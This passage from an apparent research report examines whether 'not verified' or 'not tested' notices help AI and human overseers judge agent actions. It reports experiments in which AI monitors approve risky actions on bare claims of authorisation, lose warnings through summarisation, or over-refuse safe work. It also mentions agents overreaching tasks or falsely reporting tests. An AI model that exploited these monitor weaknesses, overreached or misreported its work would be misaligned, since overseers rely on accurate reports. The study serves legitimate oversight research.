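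Guarantees also differ in how they carry over from one step to the next. Results inherit "tested" from their inputs. A chain can be undone only if every step that changed something can be undone, so the export in step 1, which changed nothing, doesn't affect whether the chain is reversible. Authorisation doesn't carry over at all, so an agent with permission to read the customer records still needs separate permission to merge them.

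Under the weakest-input rule, one early result without a guarantee causes everything built on it to be labeled "none", so most results in a long session may end up with that label. Two programming languages have dealt with this problem in opposite ways.

### "Sorry" in Lean

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. An author can fill a gap in an unfinished proof with the word "sorry". Lean then logs a warning but lets the author use the unproved theorem in later proofs. The word uses an axiom called sorryAx, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. This axiom can prove anything, including falsehoods, and according to Lean's manual, finished proofs are not meant to use it.

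Lean can trace the gap through any number of later theorems. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. If theorem A contains a "sorry", B uses A, and C uses B, then the list for C includes sorryAx, as the weakest-input rule requires.

But someone has to run the command. Lean's editor puts blue double ticks beside a theorem once its proof is accepted, and Lean's guide to validating proofs warns that these appear even when an earlier theorem contains a "sorry". On screen, C therefore looks the same as a theorem that doesn't depend on a "sorry". A harness would be misleading in the same way if it put a tick beside the merge script because the script's own test had passed. The approval request itself should therefore show the inherited status, so that the overseer doesn't have to ask for a separate report.

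Lean sometimes adds the mark itself. Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry* explains that when Lean cannot process part of a proof, it can log an error and insert a "synthetic" sorry there. A sorry can also store its position in the source file, so a reader can trace a gap back to where it began.

Automatic tracing can fail. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Thomas Zhu pointed to an example in which the function that collects axioms returned an empty list despite a "sorry". Even a complete list doesn't show whether the theorem means what its author intended. Similarly, a test log can prove that a test ran, but not that the test looked for the right problem.

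### "Unsafe" in Rust

Programs in older languages such as C can read or overwrite the wrong part of the computer's memory, a common source of security holes. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, prevents such errors in ordinary code. It can't check a few operations, such as calling a function written in C, and won't compile them unless the programmer marks them "unsafe". The label means that the programmer, not the compiler, is responsible for making sure that code is safe.

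Unlike Lean's "sorry", Rust's "unsafe" mark usually stops close to where it starts. *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (2025) describes the common practice of enclosing unsafe code in an ordinary function that handles all the dangers internally, so code that calls the function needs no mark. *Fast Summary-based Whole-program Analysis to Identify Unsafe Memory Accesses in Rust* (2023) reports that about half of all Rust functions either use unsafe code or call something that eventually does, so a reviewer would learn very little from a mark that followed every call.

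The drawback is that callers must rely on whoever wrote the enclosing function to have got it right. *Characterizing Unsafe Code Encapsulation In Real-world Rust Systems* (2024) examined four operating-system projects and found that programmers often left the mark off functions of their own that needed it. The compiler requires the mark for a built-in list of dangerous operations, but it can't detect a function that is dangerous for reasons particular to one project. A harness that enforces four named guarantees would similarly miss a fifth that nobody had listed.

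Programmers mostly say that the mark leads people to look harder. In the survey for *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (2020), half of the respondents said they wrote more tests for functions with unsafe code. *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) points out that the survey had only 20 responses, so half is about ten people.

In interviews with 26 developers experienced in unsafe Rust, 18 said they reviewed unsafe passages more thoroughly. But eight said they tested unsafe code less often than safe code, often because it dealt with hardware or with code in other languages and was hard to test. Some found the mark annoying once it was everywhere in a project. Few checked other people's libraries for unsafe code before adopting them, and 16 chose libraries by reputation. The mark seems to draw much more attention in code that developers are already reading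 than in code they only use.

The largest body of data comes from Google's Android system, which contains about 5 million lines of Rust, roughly 4% of them in unsafe blocks. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in all this code. It was in an unsafe block, and the team fixed it before release. Google's historical rate for C and C++ is closer to 1,000 per million lines, and Vander Stoep concludes that a line of unsafe Rust is less likely to contain such a bug than a line of C or C++. Vander Stoep offers three explanations: unsafe blocks get extra scrutiny, the compiler still applies checks inside them, and programmers habitually enclose them in safe functions. Google hasn't measured how much each contributes. Isolating the effect of the unsafe mark would require giving reviewers the same code with and without it, which none of this research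 does.

### Undeveloped claims in safety arguments

Engineers who build railways or aircraft often have to argue that their system is acceptably safe. Many draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), defined in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). A diagram starts from a claim such as "the signalling system is safe to operate" and splits it into smaller claims, until each one rests on evidence such as a test report. If the engineers haven't yet worked out the argument for a claim, they attach a small hollow diamond, which means "undeveloped".

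GSN has one symbol for unfinished work and another for an assumption, which Astah's *Model Elements in GSN* defines as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. A manager reading a database request would want the same distinction, because a missing test can still be run, but waiting won't produce a guarantee that nobody can check.

A computer can easily detect a claim that has no support. *Syntax in YAML*, the manual for a program that draws GSN diagrams from text files, allows unsupported claims but asks authors to mark them as undeveloped. The mark, a diamond, appears only on the unsupported claim. The claims above it look complete, so a reader who studies only the top of a large diagram won't learn that part of the argument is missing.

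### A cautious default that few programs use

The safety markings in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) show what happens when a careful rule is optional. The four markings cover whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. A tool with no markings counts as the worst case on all four. In March 2026, MCP's maintainers explained on its blog that they had made the markings optional so that tools would be easy to publish, and acknowledged that many developers leave them out. They also reported that no program showed the markings as context in its approval prompts, so an overseer might see none of them even when the publisher had filled in every field.

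The markings are also untrusted, since a publisher can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision of the standard, still tells programs to distrust markings unless they come from a trusted server. It is much stricter about a field that helps route network traffic. Programs that connect to tools over the web must drop any tool whose entry in this field is invalid, and should log the tool's name and the reason. The standard has no similar rule for safety markings.

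Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a program could use a marking it can't trust. Part of the answer is that admissions need less trust than assurances. A program that wrongly treats a tool as read-only may skip a prompt and lose data, whereas wrongly treating a tool as destructive only gives the user one unnecessary prompt. For the same reason, an overseer can usually believe a no-guarantee notice even from an unreliable agent, while a claim of "tested" needs evidence.

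A deeper limitation is that the markings describe a tool in general, not a particular use of it. The customer database tool can always destroy data, but whether last night's backup worked or this script has passed a test can change from one request to the next. In spring 2026, a group working on the Model Context Protocol still listed markings set at run time as a question to explore.

### Telling the overseer or triggering a rule

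The same blog post suggests asking whether any proposed marking is a hint or a contract. Similarly, a no-guarantee notice may only inform the overseer, who then decides, or it may trigger a rule that takes effect whether or not anyone reads the notice.

GSN's diamond informs readers but doesn't block anything. Lean's "sorry" can do both, depending on the tool. In everyday work it produces a warning, but a program called comparator rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside a permitted list. Lean's guide recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed proofs written by AI. AXLE's *verify proof* describes another checker that rejects "sorry" by default but lets the user name particular theorems that may still contain it. In Rust, a project can tell the compiler to refuse all unsafe code, although only two of the 26 developers in the interviews worked on libraries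 with such a setting. According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, can block tools marked destructive without showing a prompt.

The earlier invented example of 1,000 database scripts shows the difference. In it, 12 of the 600 tested scripts and 80 of the 400 untested ones are harmful. Suppose the overseer approves everything, and the harness can respond to "not tested" in one of four ways. A second reviewer stops 80% of the harmful scripts but also 10% of the sound ones. A late test catches 90% of the harmful scripts and passes all the sound ones.

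| Response to "not tested" | Unsafe approved | Legitimate approved | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a notice, which the overseer ignores | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Refuse the script | 13% | 65% | 52 points |
| Send it to a second reviewer | 30% | 96% | 66 points |
| Run the missing test | 22% | 100% | 78 points |

All three triggers work even though the overseer pays no attention. Refusal lets through the fewest harmful scripts, but it also blocks 320 sound ones and gives an agent trying to finish its task the strongest reason to falsely write "tested". Running the test does best on these numbers because it supplies the missing information, which refusal doesn't.

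Triggers also make it harder to tell whether notices affect anyone's judgement. If a company introduces notices and automatic refusals in the same month and harmful approvals fall, the refusals alone may have caused the drop.

If the schema records why a guarantee is missing, a harness can respond differently to each reason. It can refuse a script that failed its test, run the test if nobody has tried, and send an unchecked claim of authorisation to the database owner. Some guarantees can't be checked by anyone, such as whether a script stays within a vaguely worded task. For these, the harness can only show the "no guarantee" notice and let the overseer decide.

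## Does a no-guarantee notice change what AI overseers approve?

A notice that triggers no rule can only have an effect by changing the overseer's decision. This is easy to measure with an AI overseer, because a researcher can give the same model two versions of a request that differ by a few words and compare the approvals. Hu did this for *Silence Is Endorsement*. The word "unverified" made some models stop approving almost completely and made no difference to others.

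### One action, four notes

Hu wrote 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard or issuing a customer a $480 refund. An overseer should approve these if somebody has verified the authorisation and refuse them otherwise. Another 16 actions were safe, such as adding a new colleague to the team's shared calendar, and an overseer should always approve those. Each action came with one of four notes.

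| Version | What the note says about authorisation |
|---|---|
| No claim | Nothing |
| Marked unverified | "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" |
| Bare claim | "this action is authorized" |
| Marked verified | "VERIFIED: this action is authorized" |

The second version is a no-guarantee notice, but it repeats the claim it warns about. The bare claim leaves out whether anyone has checked it.

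Eleven models played the overseer, with a standard prompt asking whether the action was safe and authorised. Nine were small open-weight models, whose names below include their size in billions of parameters. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, run on their makers' servers. For the open models, Hu measured the probability that the model would answer "approve" rather than "refuse". For the other two, Hu counted approvals in five sampled answers per request. These are the approval rates for the 40 risky actions:

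| Overseer | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.3% | 78.1% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.0% | 83.0% | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
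| OLMo-2-7B | 30.4% | 64.8% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2% | 88.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

Every model treated a bare claim much like a verified one, with less than six points between the two. When a claim didn't mention a check, the models approved almost as if the check had taken place, whereas people in the number-guessing experiment took silence as mildly bad news.

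Removing the label raised approval by 38 to 93 percentage points on five models (Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini). The label had almost no effect on others. Mistral approved every risky action marked unverified, and Qwen2.5-3B approved 99.4% of them.

Surprisingly, seven of the eleven models approved an action more often when its authorisation was marked unverified than when it carried no claim at all (first two columns). Qwen2.5-3B's approval rate rose from 4% to 99.4%. The word "authorized" seems to have affected the models' decisions more than the warning in front of it.

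The results were similar for requests written by other researchers. Hu gave 250 unsafe tool-use requests from the ATBench benchmark to nine open models, this time including one with 32 billion parameters. On average, the models approved 53.0% of the requests with no note, 62.9% when a note marked as unverified said that a supervisor had reportedly authorised the action, and 73.5% when the note lacked that mark. On 754 harmful prompts from another benchmark, WildGuard, the corresponding figures were 15.6%, 22.5% and 29.8%.

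This is a reason to keep the unchecked claim out of the notice. In the database example, the request could read "Authorisation not verified" and put the agent's claim about the data team's agreement behind a link. Hu didn't test a notice without a claim, so how well this would work is unknown.

### How the label gets lost

In a long session the overseer often reads a summary or a stored note instead of the original message. Hu had five small models summarise notes containing the unverified label, then had two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judge how much of the label remained in 60 of the summaries. Between 10% and 13% of these presented the authorisation as plain fact, depending on the judge. Including summaries that kept only a weaker hint of the label raised the figure to 17%. Nearly all the summaries that presented the authorisation as plain fact came from the smallest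 summariser.

Memory notes, which compress the text for later use, lost the label's meaning much more often. Among 250 notes from five models, the loss rate ranged from 36% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B lost none of the labels in its 12 summaries, so the kind of rewriting seems to matter at least as much as the model.

A label can also stop working even when its wording is kept. In one note, "Verification not available" came in a separate sentence after a statement that the action "is authorized and within policy." Hu measured the effect of such notes in a chain where one model summarised the request, a second compressed the summary and a third made the decision. A more faithful summariser raised the share of notes that kept some wording about verification from 59% to 98%, but approval of risky actions fell only from 58% to 48% with one overseer and from 53% to 43%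 with another. With so few requests, even this drop could be due to chance. The same two overseers had approved between 0% and 4% of risky actions when the label was in its original place.

Compressing a long session also loses this kind of text. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real user sessions and found that the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. A user's "don't touch the billing table" is therefore much more likely to be lost than the request to merge duplicates.

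*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) suggests that compression drops qualifiers because they look like words that don't carry the answer, which compression is supposed to remove. To test this, Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with the doubt in brackets and one with the doubt in a labelled field, such as "CERTAINTY: unverified". A model then had to compress eight notes into a total of 25 words, or 12 words in the harder version. The doubt survived in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 56.1% and 40.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Padding the bracketed version didn't help.

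In the 25-word version, Haiku dropped the claim altogether about as often in both forms (45% and 52%). The main difference was that it stored 28% of the bracketed claims as bare fact, but only 11% of the labelled ones. This helps an overseer more than a drop in missing claims would, because an overseer may ask about a missing claim but probably won't question one stored as fact.

Labelled fields don't reliably preserve doubt, however. Most of Kwon's labelled notes on Haiku still lost it, and Hu found that the best format depends on the summariser. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the status in at least 85% of notes that held it in a structured field and in no more than 25% of those that held it in prose. Llama-3.1-8B preserved it in 10% of the structured notes and in all of the prose ones. A status that the harness carries outside the text, as in the schema described earlier, doesn't depend on how the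 model summarises the note.

### More caution, hardly more discernment

The 16 safe actions help show whether the label improved the overseers' judgement or only made them more cautious. Hu tested three overseers on all 56 actions, first with the label intact and then after a summariser and a memory compressor had rewritten the notes.

| Overseer | Notes | Risky approved | Safe approved | Approval gap |
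|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Label intact | 5% | 43% | 38 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | After the chain | 81% | 100% | 19 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Label intact | 4% | 53% | 49 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After the chain | 67% | 100% | 33 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Label intact | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | After the chain | 57% | 100% | 43 points |
| Average | Label intact | 3% | 32% | 29 points |
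| Average | After the chain | 68% | 100% | 32 points |

On average, overseers approved 32% of safe actions and 3% of risky ones with the label, a gap of 29 percentage points. After the chain had rewritten the notes, they approved 100% and 68%, a gap of 32 points. The label prevented nearly all the risky approvals, but it also blocked about two-thirds of the safe actions and didn't make overseers better at telling the two apart.

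The average combines very different results. The label doubled Llama's gap and widened Qwen2.5-7B's, but eliminated the gap for Qwen2.5-14B, which refused everything. With only 16 safe actions and three overseers, none of these figures is precise. Qwen2.5-7B also approved far fewer marked actions here (4%) than in the first experiment (49.5%), so small differences between tests may greatly affect the results.

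This is also a hard test of the label, because the safe actions carried it too, so it couldn't help an overseer tell them from the unsafe ones. The overseer had to realise that adding a colleague to a calendar needs no special authorisation, verified or not.

For a system with compulsory statements, it is fairer to compare only the 40 risky actions, since an overseer should approve them when they are marked verified and refuse them when they are marked unverified. In the first experiment, the two approval rates differed by 94 points for DeepSeek, 89 for Qwen2.5-14B, 56 for Llama, 52 for GPT-4o-mini, 44 for Qwen2.5-7B, and between 0 and about 22 for the other six models. When a bare claim replaced the unverified statement, the difference was under six points on every model. So some AI overseers can use the notice to make better decisions, provided it appears only where the guarantee matters.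 This supports letting the harness mark a guarantee "not applicable" for routine actions.

### Wording, position and instructions

If a label fails, the obvious repairs are to change its wording, move it or tell the overseer to take it seriously. Hu tried all three. For the wording, three overseers read different labels on the same 40 risky actions:

| Label on the claim | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
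|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| "Unverified" | 5% | 49% | 16% |
| "Unconfirmed" | 15% | 56% | 10% |
| "Requester-reported" | 19% | 67% | 87% |
| An explicit warning | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(Hu ran Qwen2.5-14B at lower numerical precision here, so its figures differ slightly from the earlier ones.)

"Requester-reported" identifies the claim's source, but the overseer has to infer that nobody checked the claim, which Qwen2.5-14B mostly failed to do. With the explicit warning, the models approved no risky actions, but this comparison included no safe ones, so the warning may have made the models refuse everything.

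Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found similar differences on somewhat larger models. An agent had to grant or refuse access using a memory note that called a user, Alice, an administrator, although she had permission only to view files. When the note stated this flatly, all five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 granted none, Llama 70B granted 24%, and GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 72B granted 40%. When it said that her status was "recorded but never verified", every model granted 1% or less.

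A separate test used a milder label, saying that the record was old and "not reconciled". GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 72B wrongly granted 77% of requests with or without the label, while Sonnet's rate fell from 77% to 18% with it. The tests differ in more than the label's wording, but saying plainly that nobody has verified something seems safer than using a bookkeeping term like "not reconciled".

The label's position also matters, though the evidence is thin. Hu added the label back at the end of 15 notes that had lost it in the chain. Approval fell by 15 to 27 points but stayed far above its level with the original label. Putting the label beside the claim worked better than putting it at the end, but Hu could compare the two on only four notes per overseer, because the claim had disappeared from the other 11.

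For the third repair, Hu told six overseers to count authorisation only if someone had verified it, and otherwise to refuse or escalate. This stopped Qwen2.5-7B and 14B from approving more risky actions when the label was missing than when it was present. The missing label affected Qwen2.5-1.5B more than before, and Llama began refusing many safe actions even when their authorisation was marked verified.

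Kwon's experiment used a stronger instruction, telling the agent that the note was unreliable and to escalate any decision that depended on the note. Wrong grants fell to zero on all five models. But when Kwon repeated the test with a correct note, all five escalated every request. Even with the mild label, Sonnet needlessly escalated 42% of the requests in that test and Haiku 74%.

A second source did restore good decisions. When the three models that Kwon tested could check the note against a staff directory, they refused every request that Alice had no right to make and granted the legitimate ones. No rewording of the notice came close to this result. The directory served the same purpose that the missing test log or approved ticket would serve for the database script, though it was always right, unlike real directories.

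### A failed check and a missing one

Hu's models chose between a verified claim and one that nobody had checked, but were never shown a claim that had failed its check. Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested that case in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, using ten larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Each model negotiated the sale of an invention and chose how much of it to reveal. In some versions, the prompt said the negotiation was running inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that would delete the conversation if there was no deal. The model might also get an attestation, a proof from the hardware that the right program is running there. The environment and the attestation were both simulated. Another model scored each reply from 0, for revealing nothing, to 1, for revealing everything.

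| Evidence of security | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| Prompt says the environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| Prompt says it is secure; no attestation | 0.45 |
| Prompt says it is secure; attestation passes | 0.47 |
| Prompt says it is secure; attestation fails | 0.09 |

A failed attestation reduced disclosure in all ten models, by between 40% and 99%, compared with no attestation. A passed attestation increased disclosure in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it rose from 0.24 to 0.64. It reduced disclosure in the other three, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it fell from 0.57 to 0.16. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect danger signals but can't reliably verify safety.

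The models in this experiment chose what to reveal, not what to approve, and a cautious negotiator may have reasons to hold back that an overseer doesn't. A failed check also gives more reason for alarm than an absent one. In the version without an attestation, the model had no tool for requesting one and wasn't told it was missing, so that version didn't test a no-guarantee notice. The models' strong reaction to a failed check therefore doesn't show how they would treat a notice.

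Prompting may help a model notice for itself that evidence is missing. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) asked seven AI models to judge agents' work from records of what the agents had done. They then hid part of each record, for instance by combining several steps into one or by showing only the result of a task that the agent had delegated to another agent. About 31% of the initially correct verdicts became wrong or disappeared when steps were combined or delegated work was hidden, and 20% did so when earlier history was cut. Restoring the hidden details recovered 85.5% of the failures.

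Models that judged the record directly were more likely to give a wrong verdict, while models that first had to list the visible evidence and decide whether it was sufficient were more likely to give no verdict. When an overseer is reviewing a destructive database script, giving no verdict is usually better than giving a wrong one, because somebody can still fetch the missing log.

### How AI judges treat hedged statements

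Research on AI judges, which grade other models' answers, suggests that a model refuses actions marked "unverified" partly because it marks down anything that sounds doubtful. It may also be responding to the lack of verification itself.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, gave five LLM judges a question, a reference answer and another model's answer to mark as right or wrong. They also tested the answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" added, which shouldn't affect the verdict because the judge can compare the answer with the reference. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers without these hedges but only 47.8% with them. GPT-4o's rate fell from 92.7% to 73.7% and Llama-3-70B's from 94.8% to 91.8%, while GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly. Human judges' accuracy barely changed, from 87.3% without hedges to 87.0%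 with them.

This may explain why Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the worst-affected judge, responded so strongly to Hu's label on safe actions as well as risky ones. An accurate "not tested" notice could lead a judge to reject a sound script for the same reason.

Confident wording can also make a worse answer win. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote pairs of answers so that the better one sounded less sure and the worse one sounded more sure. The rewriting reversed 5.9% of the previously correct verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10.3% of those from OpenAI's o4-mini and 68.4% of those from Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge. Thirteen of the 18 judges had between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't explain the reversals, though, since one judge with 8 billion parameters reversed only 6.3%.

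Most of the evidence on labels and hedges therefore comes from models that are small, old or both, and it may not carry over to the strongest ones. The best indication of whether it does is *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven recent models on borderline refund, warranty and claim requests, each shown with three similar past cases labelled either "approve" or "deny". Changing the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised approval of the new request by 39 points on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28 on Claude Haiku 5.5, 23 on GPT-6 Luna and 11 on Claude Sonnet 5.5. An instruction not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect on DeepSeek by only about ten points. On the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the "approve" labels did not detectably raise approval.

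The largest models still responded to the cases themselves. With the labels removed, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved refusal, perhaps because hot water that runs out after ten minutes looks like a minor complaint beside a holiday flat with no water at all. The labels also described other people's cases rather than a missing guarantee, so a large model that sensibly ignores them might still pay attention to a notice such as "not tested on a copy". Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not receive such a notice in any of these experiments.

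## Does a no-guarantee notice change what human overseers approve?

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would show people the same proposed action with and without a notice such as "Not tested on a copy" and count the approvals, as Hu did with AI overseers. The closest studies either changed several parts of the request at once or measured whether people believed an AI's answer, not whether they approved its action.

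### Four ways to show the same request

The closest study of approvals is by Hossain and colleagues, whose monitoring system returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, and 20 used each of four interfaces. Each volunteer reviewed 12 actions that an agent proposed, six of which broke the user's instructions. The study collected 960 decisions.

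The simplest was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. Another added the exact details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The last, the consequence view, contained the same facts as the log but connected them. For the invoice data, it quoted the user's restriction to summary totals and stated above the buttons that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the recorded steps.

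| Interface | Unsafe approved | Legitimate approved | Approval gap | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 points | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 46.7 points | 23 seconds |
| Time-ordered log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55.0 points | 39 seconds |
| Consequence view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.7 points | 33 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by about 31 points from the first row to the last, while legitimate approvals fell by only 6, so most of the improvement came from better judgement rather than general caution. The gap between legitimate and unsafe approvals grew by about 25 points, of which about 18 came from giving people more facts and about 7 from arranging the facts better. This is mildly encouraging for no-guarantee notices, because "Not tested on a copy" is also an extra fact.

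It is uncertain whether the consequence view changes what people approve. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. For legitimate approvals, they estimate a fall of 1.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5. With each interface, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they don't say whether they assigned people to interfaces at random.

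The volunteers never saw the word "unknown", or any other verdict from the monitor, because a verdict would have given the consequence view a fact that the log lacked. The researchers tested the monitor separately on 240 scripted decision points, half of them violations. Their counts show how much each verdict was worth:

| Monitor's verdict | Violations | Legitimate actions | Share that were violations |
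|---|---|---|---|
| "Violation" | 107 | 5 | 96% |
| "Unknown" | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| "Allowed" | 7 | 113 | 6% |

If the monitor had reported "unknown" cases as "allowed", violations would have made up 10% of the allowed group instead of 6%. Eight cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they illustrate why a system shouldn't treat an action as allowed when evidence is missing. Blocking every unknown case also prevents legitimate work. When the researchers removed part of the monitor's records, blocking the unknown cases left only 76.7% of legitimate tasks completed. They suggest sending such cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. That would be a no-guarantee notice, but they haven't tested it.

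### Requests that don't mention the limits of the task

One of the four guarantees for the customer database is that the script stays within the task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measures what people approve when they have to judge this for themselves. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. 11 were necessary for the tasks, and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. The prompts described each action in plain words, including any recipient or price, but didn't mark which actions went too far.

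Yan compared three permission methods. One group approved or refused each action themselves. For the second group, an AI model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and sent the user the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Method | People | Approval rate when asked about overreach | Overreach carried out |
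|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| AI model screens first | 44 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| User writes rules | 35 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

People who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary actions, but they also approved about 40% of the extra ones. With an approval gap of about 54 points, they could clearly tell many of the extra actions from the necessary ones.

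Results from the group with the AI screener suggest that people may miss a warning that isn't explained. Of the 10 prompts this group saw, 7 concerned overreach, compared with 7 of 18 for people who saw everything. Getting a prompt was therefore a warning, but the group approved overreach at least as often. Perhaps they didn't work out what a prompt implied, much as receivers in the number game didn't work out what a blank implied. They wouldn't have needed to work it out if the prompt had read "Not part of the task you set".

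The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach. The share of overreach carried out was also highest in this group, so the approval rate isn't just a result of stricter people choosing "never" and seeing fewer prompts. But Yan recruited some of the group later, without random assignment, so its members may have differed from the others. All three groups reported similarly high levels of control, so an overseer's feeling of control is poor evidence that a permission system works.

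Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, because some overreach is harmless. For example, 88% of the people who saw every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many would probably have been glad of the call. Yan's figures therefore can't be compared directly with the unsafe approval rates in the invoice study.

### Showing what the agent assumed

An interface can also reveal weak points by listing the agent's assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in the last of three 12-person studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, steps and screenshots as it works.

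The first study looked at how people check the agent's work with the standard display. Participants found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and the person and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, the agent's log listed three items as added to a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser had only two.

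In the second study, people judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary built around the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

The third study tested a new interface that spelled out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it. Their accuracy changed by 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so all three numbers are rough.

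The rise in confidence is a bad sign for approval requests, because a neat list of four guarantees might make the whole request look careful even if two of the lines read "no guarantee". Also, a reader who sees the assumption "Assumed that both children need tickets" learns what the agent did but still has to realise that nobody checked it, whereas the notice "Not checked against the task" makes this explicit.

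Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that reviewers also need help with what is missing from the agent's account, such as sources the agent never opened and information it looked for but didn't find. A fixed list of guarantees helps here because the harness checks for a test even if the agent never thought to run one.

Developers do want more of this information. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure about everything else. Their decisions depended on how risky and broad an action was, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems show more clearly whether an action can be undone, and distinguish what an agent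 is allowed to do from what the user intended. These recommendations match two of the four guarantees for the database script, "can be undone" and "within the task".

They also recommend letting people reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. This would be especially useful after a no-guarantee notice. A manager who reads "Not tested on a copy" may want the agent to run the test and ask again, but an agent that is told only "no" could abandon the merge or look for another way to do it.

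These are preferences, and the browser study shows that an interface can make people faster and more confident without making them more accurate.

### An AI that admits it has no data

*You Always Get an Answer* (Kaate, Salminen and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI-generated characters, came much closer to comparing notice with silence, though by accident. In it, 54 people questioned characters based on survey results. The survey had no answer to one of the questions, so the correct response was to select "No answer". Of the 39 users who were told that the character had no data on the subject, 33 (85%) answered correctly, compared with only 4 of the 15 (27%) who weren't told.

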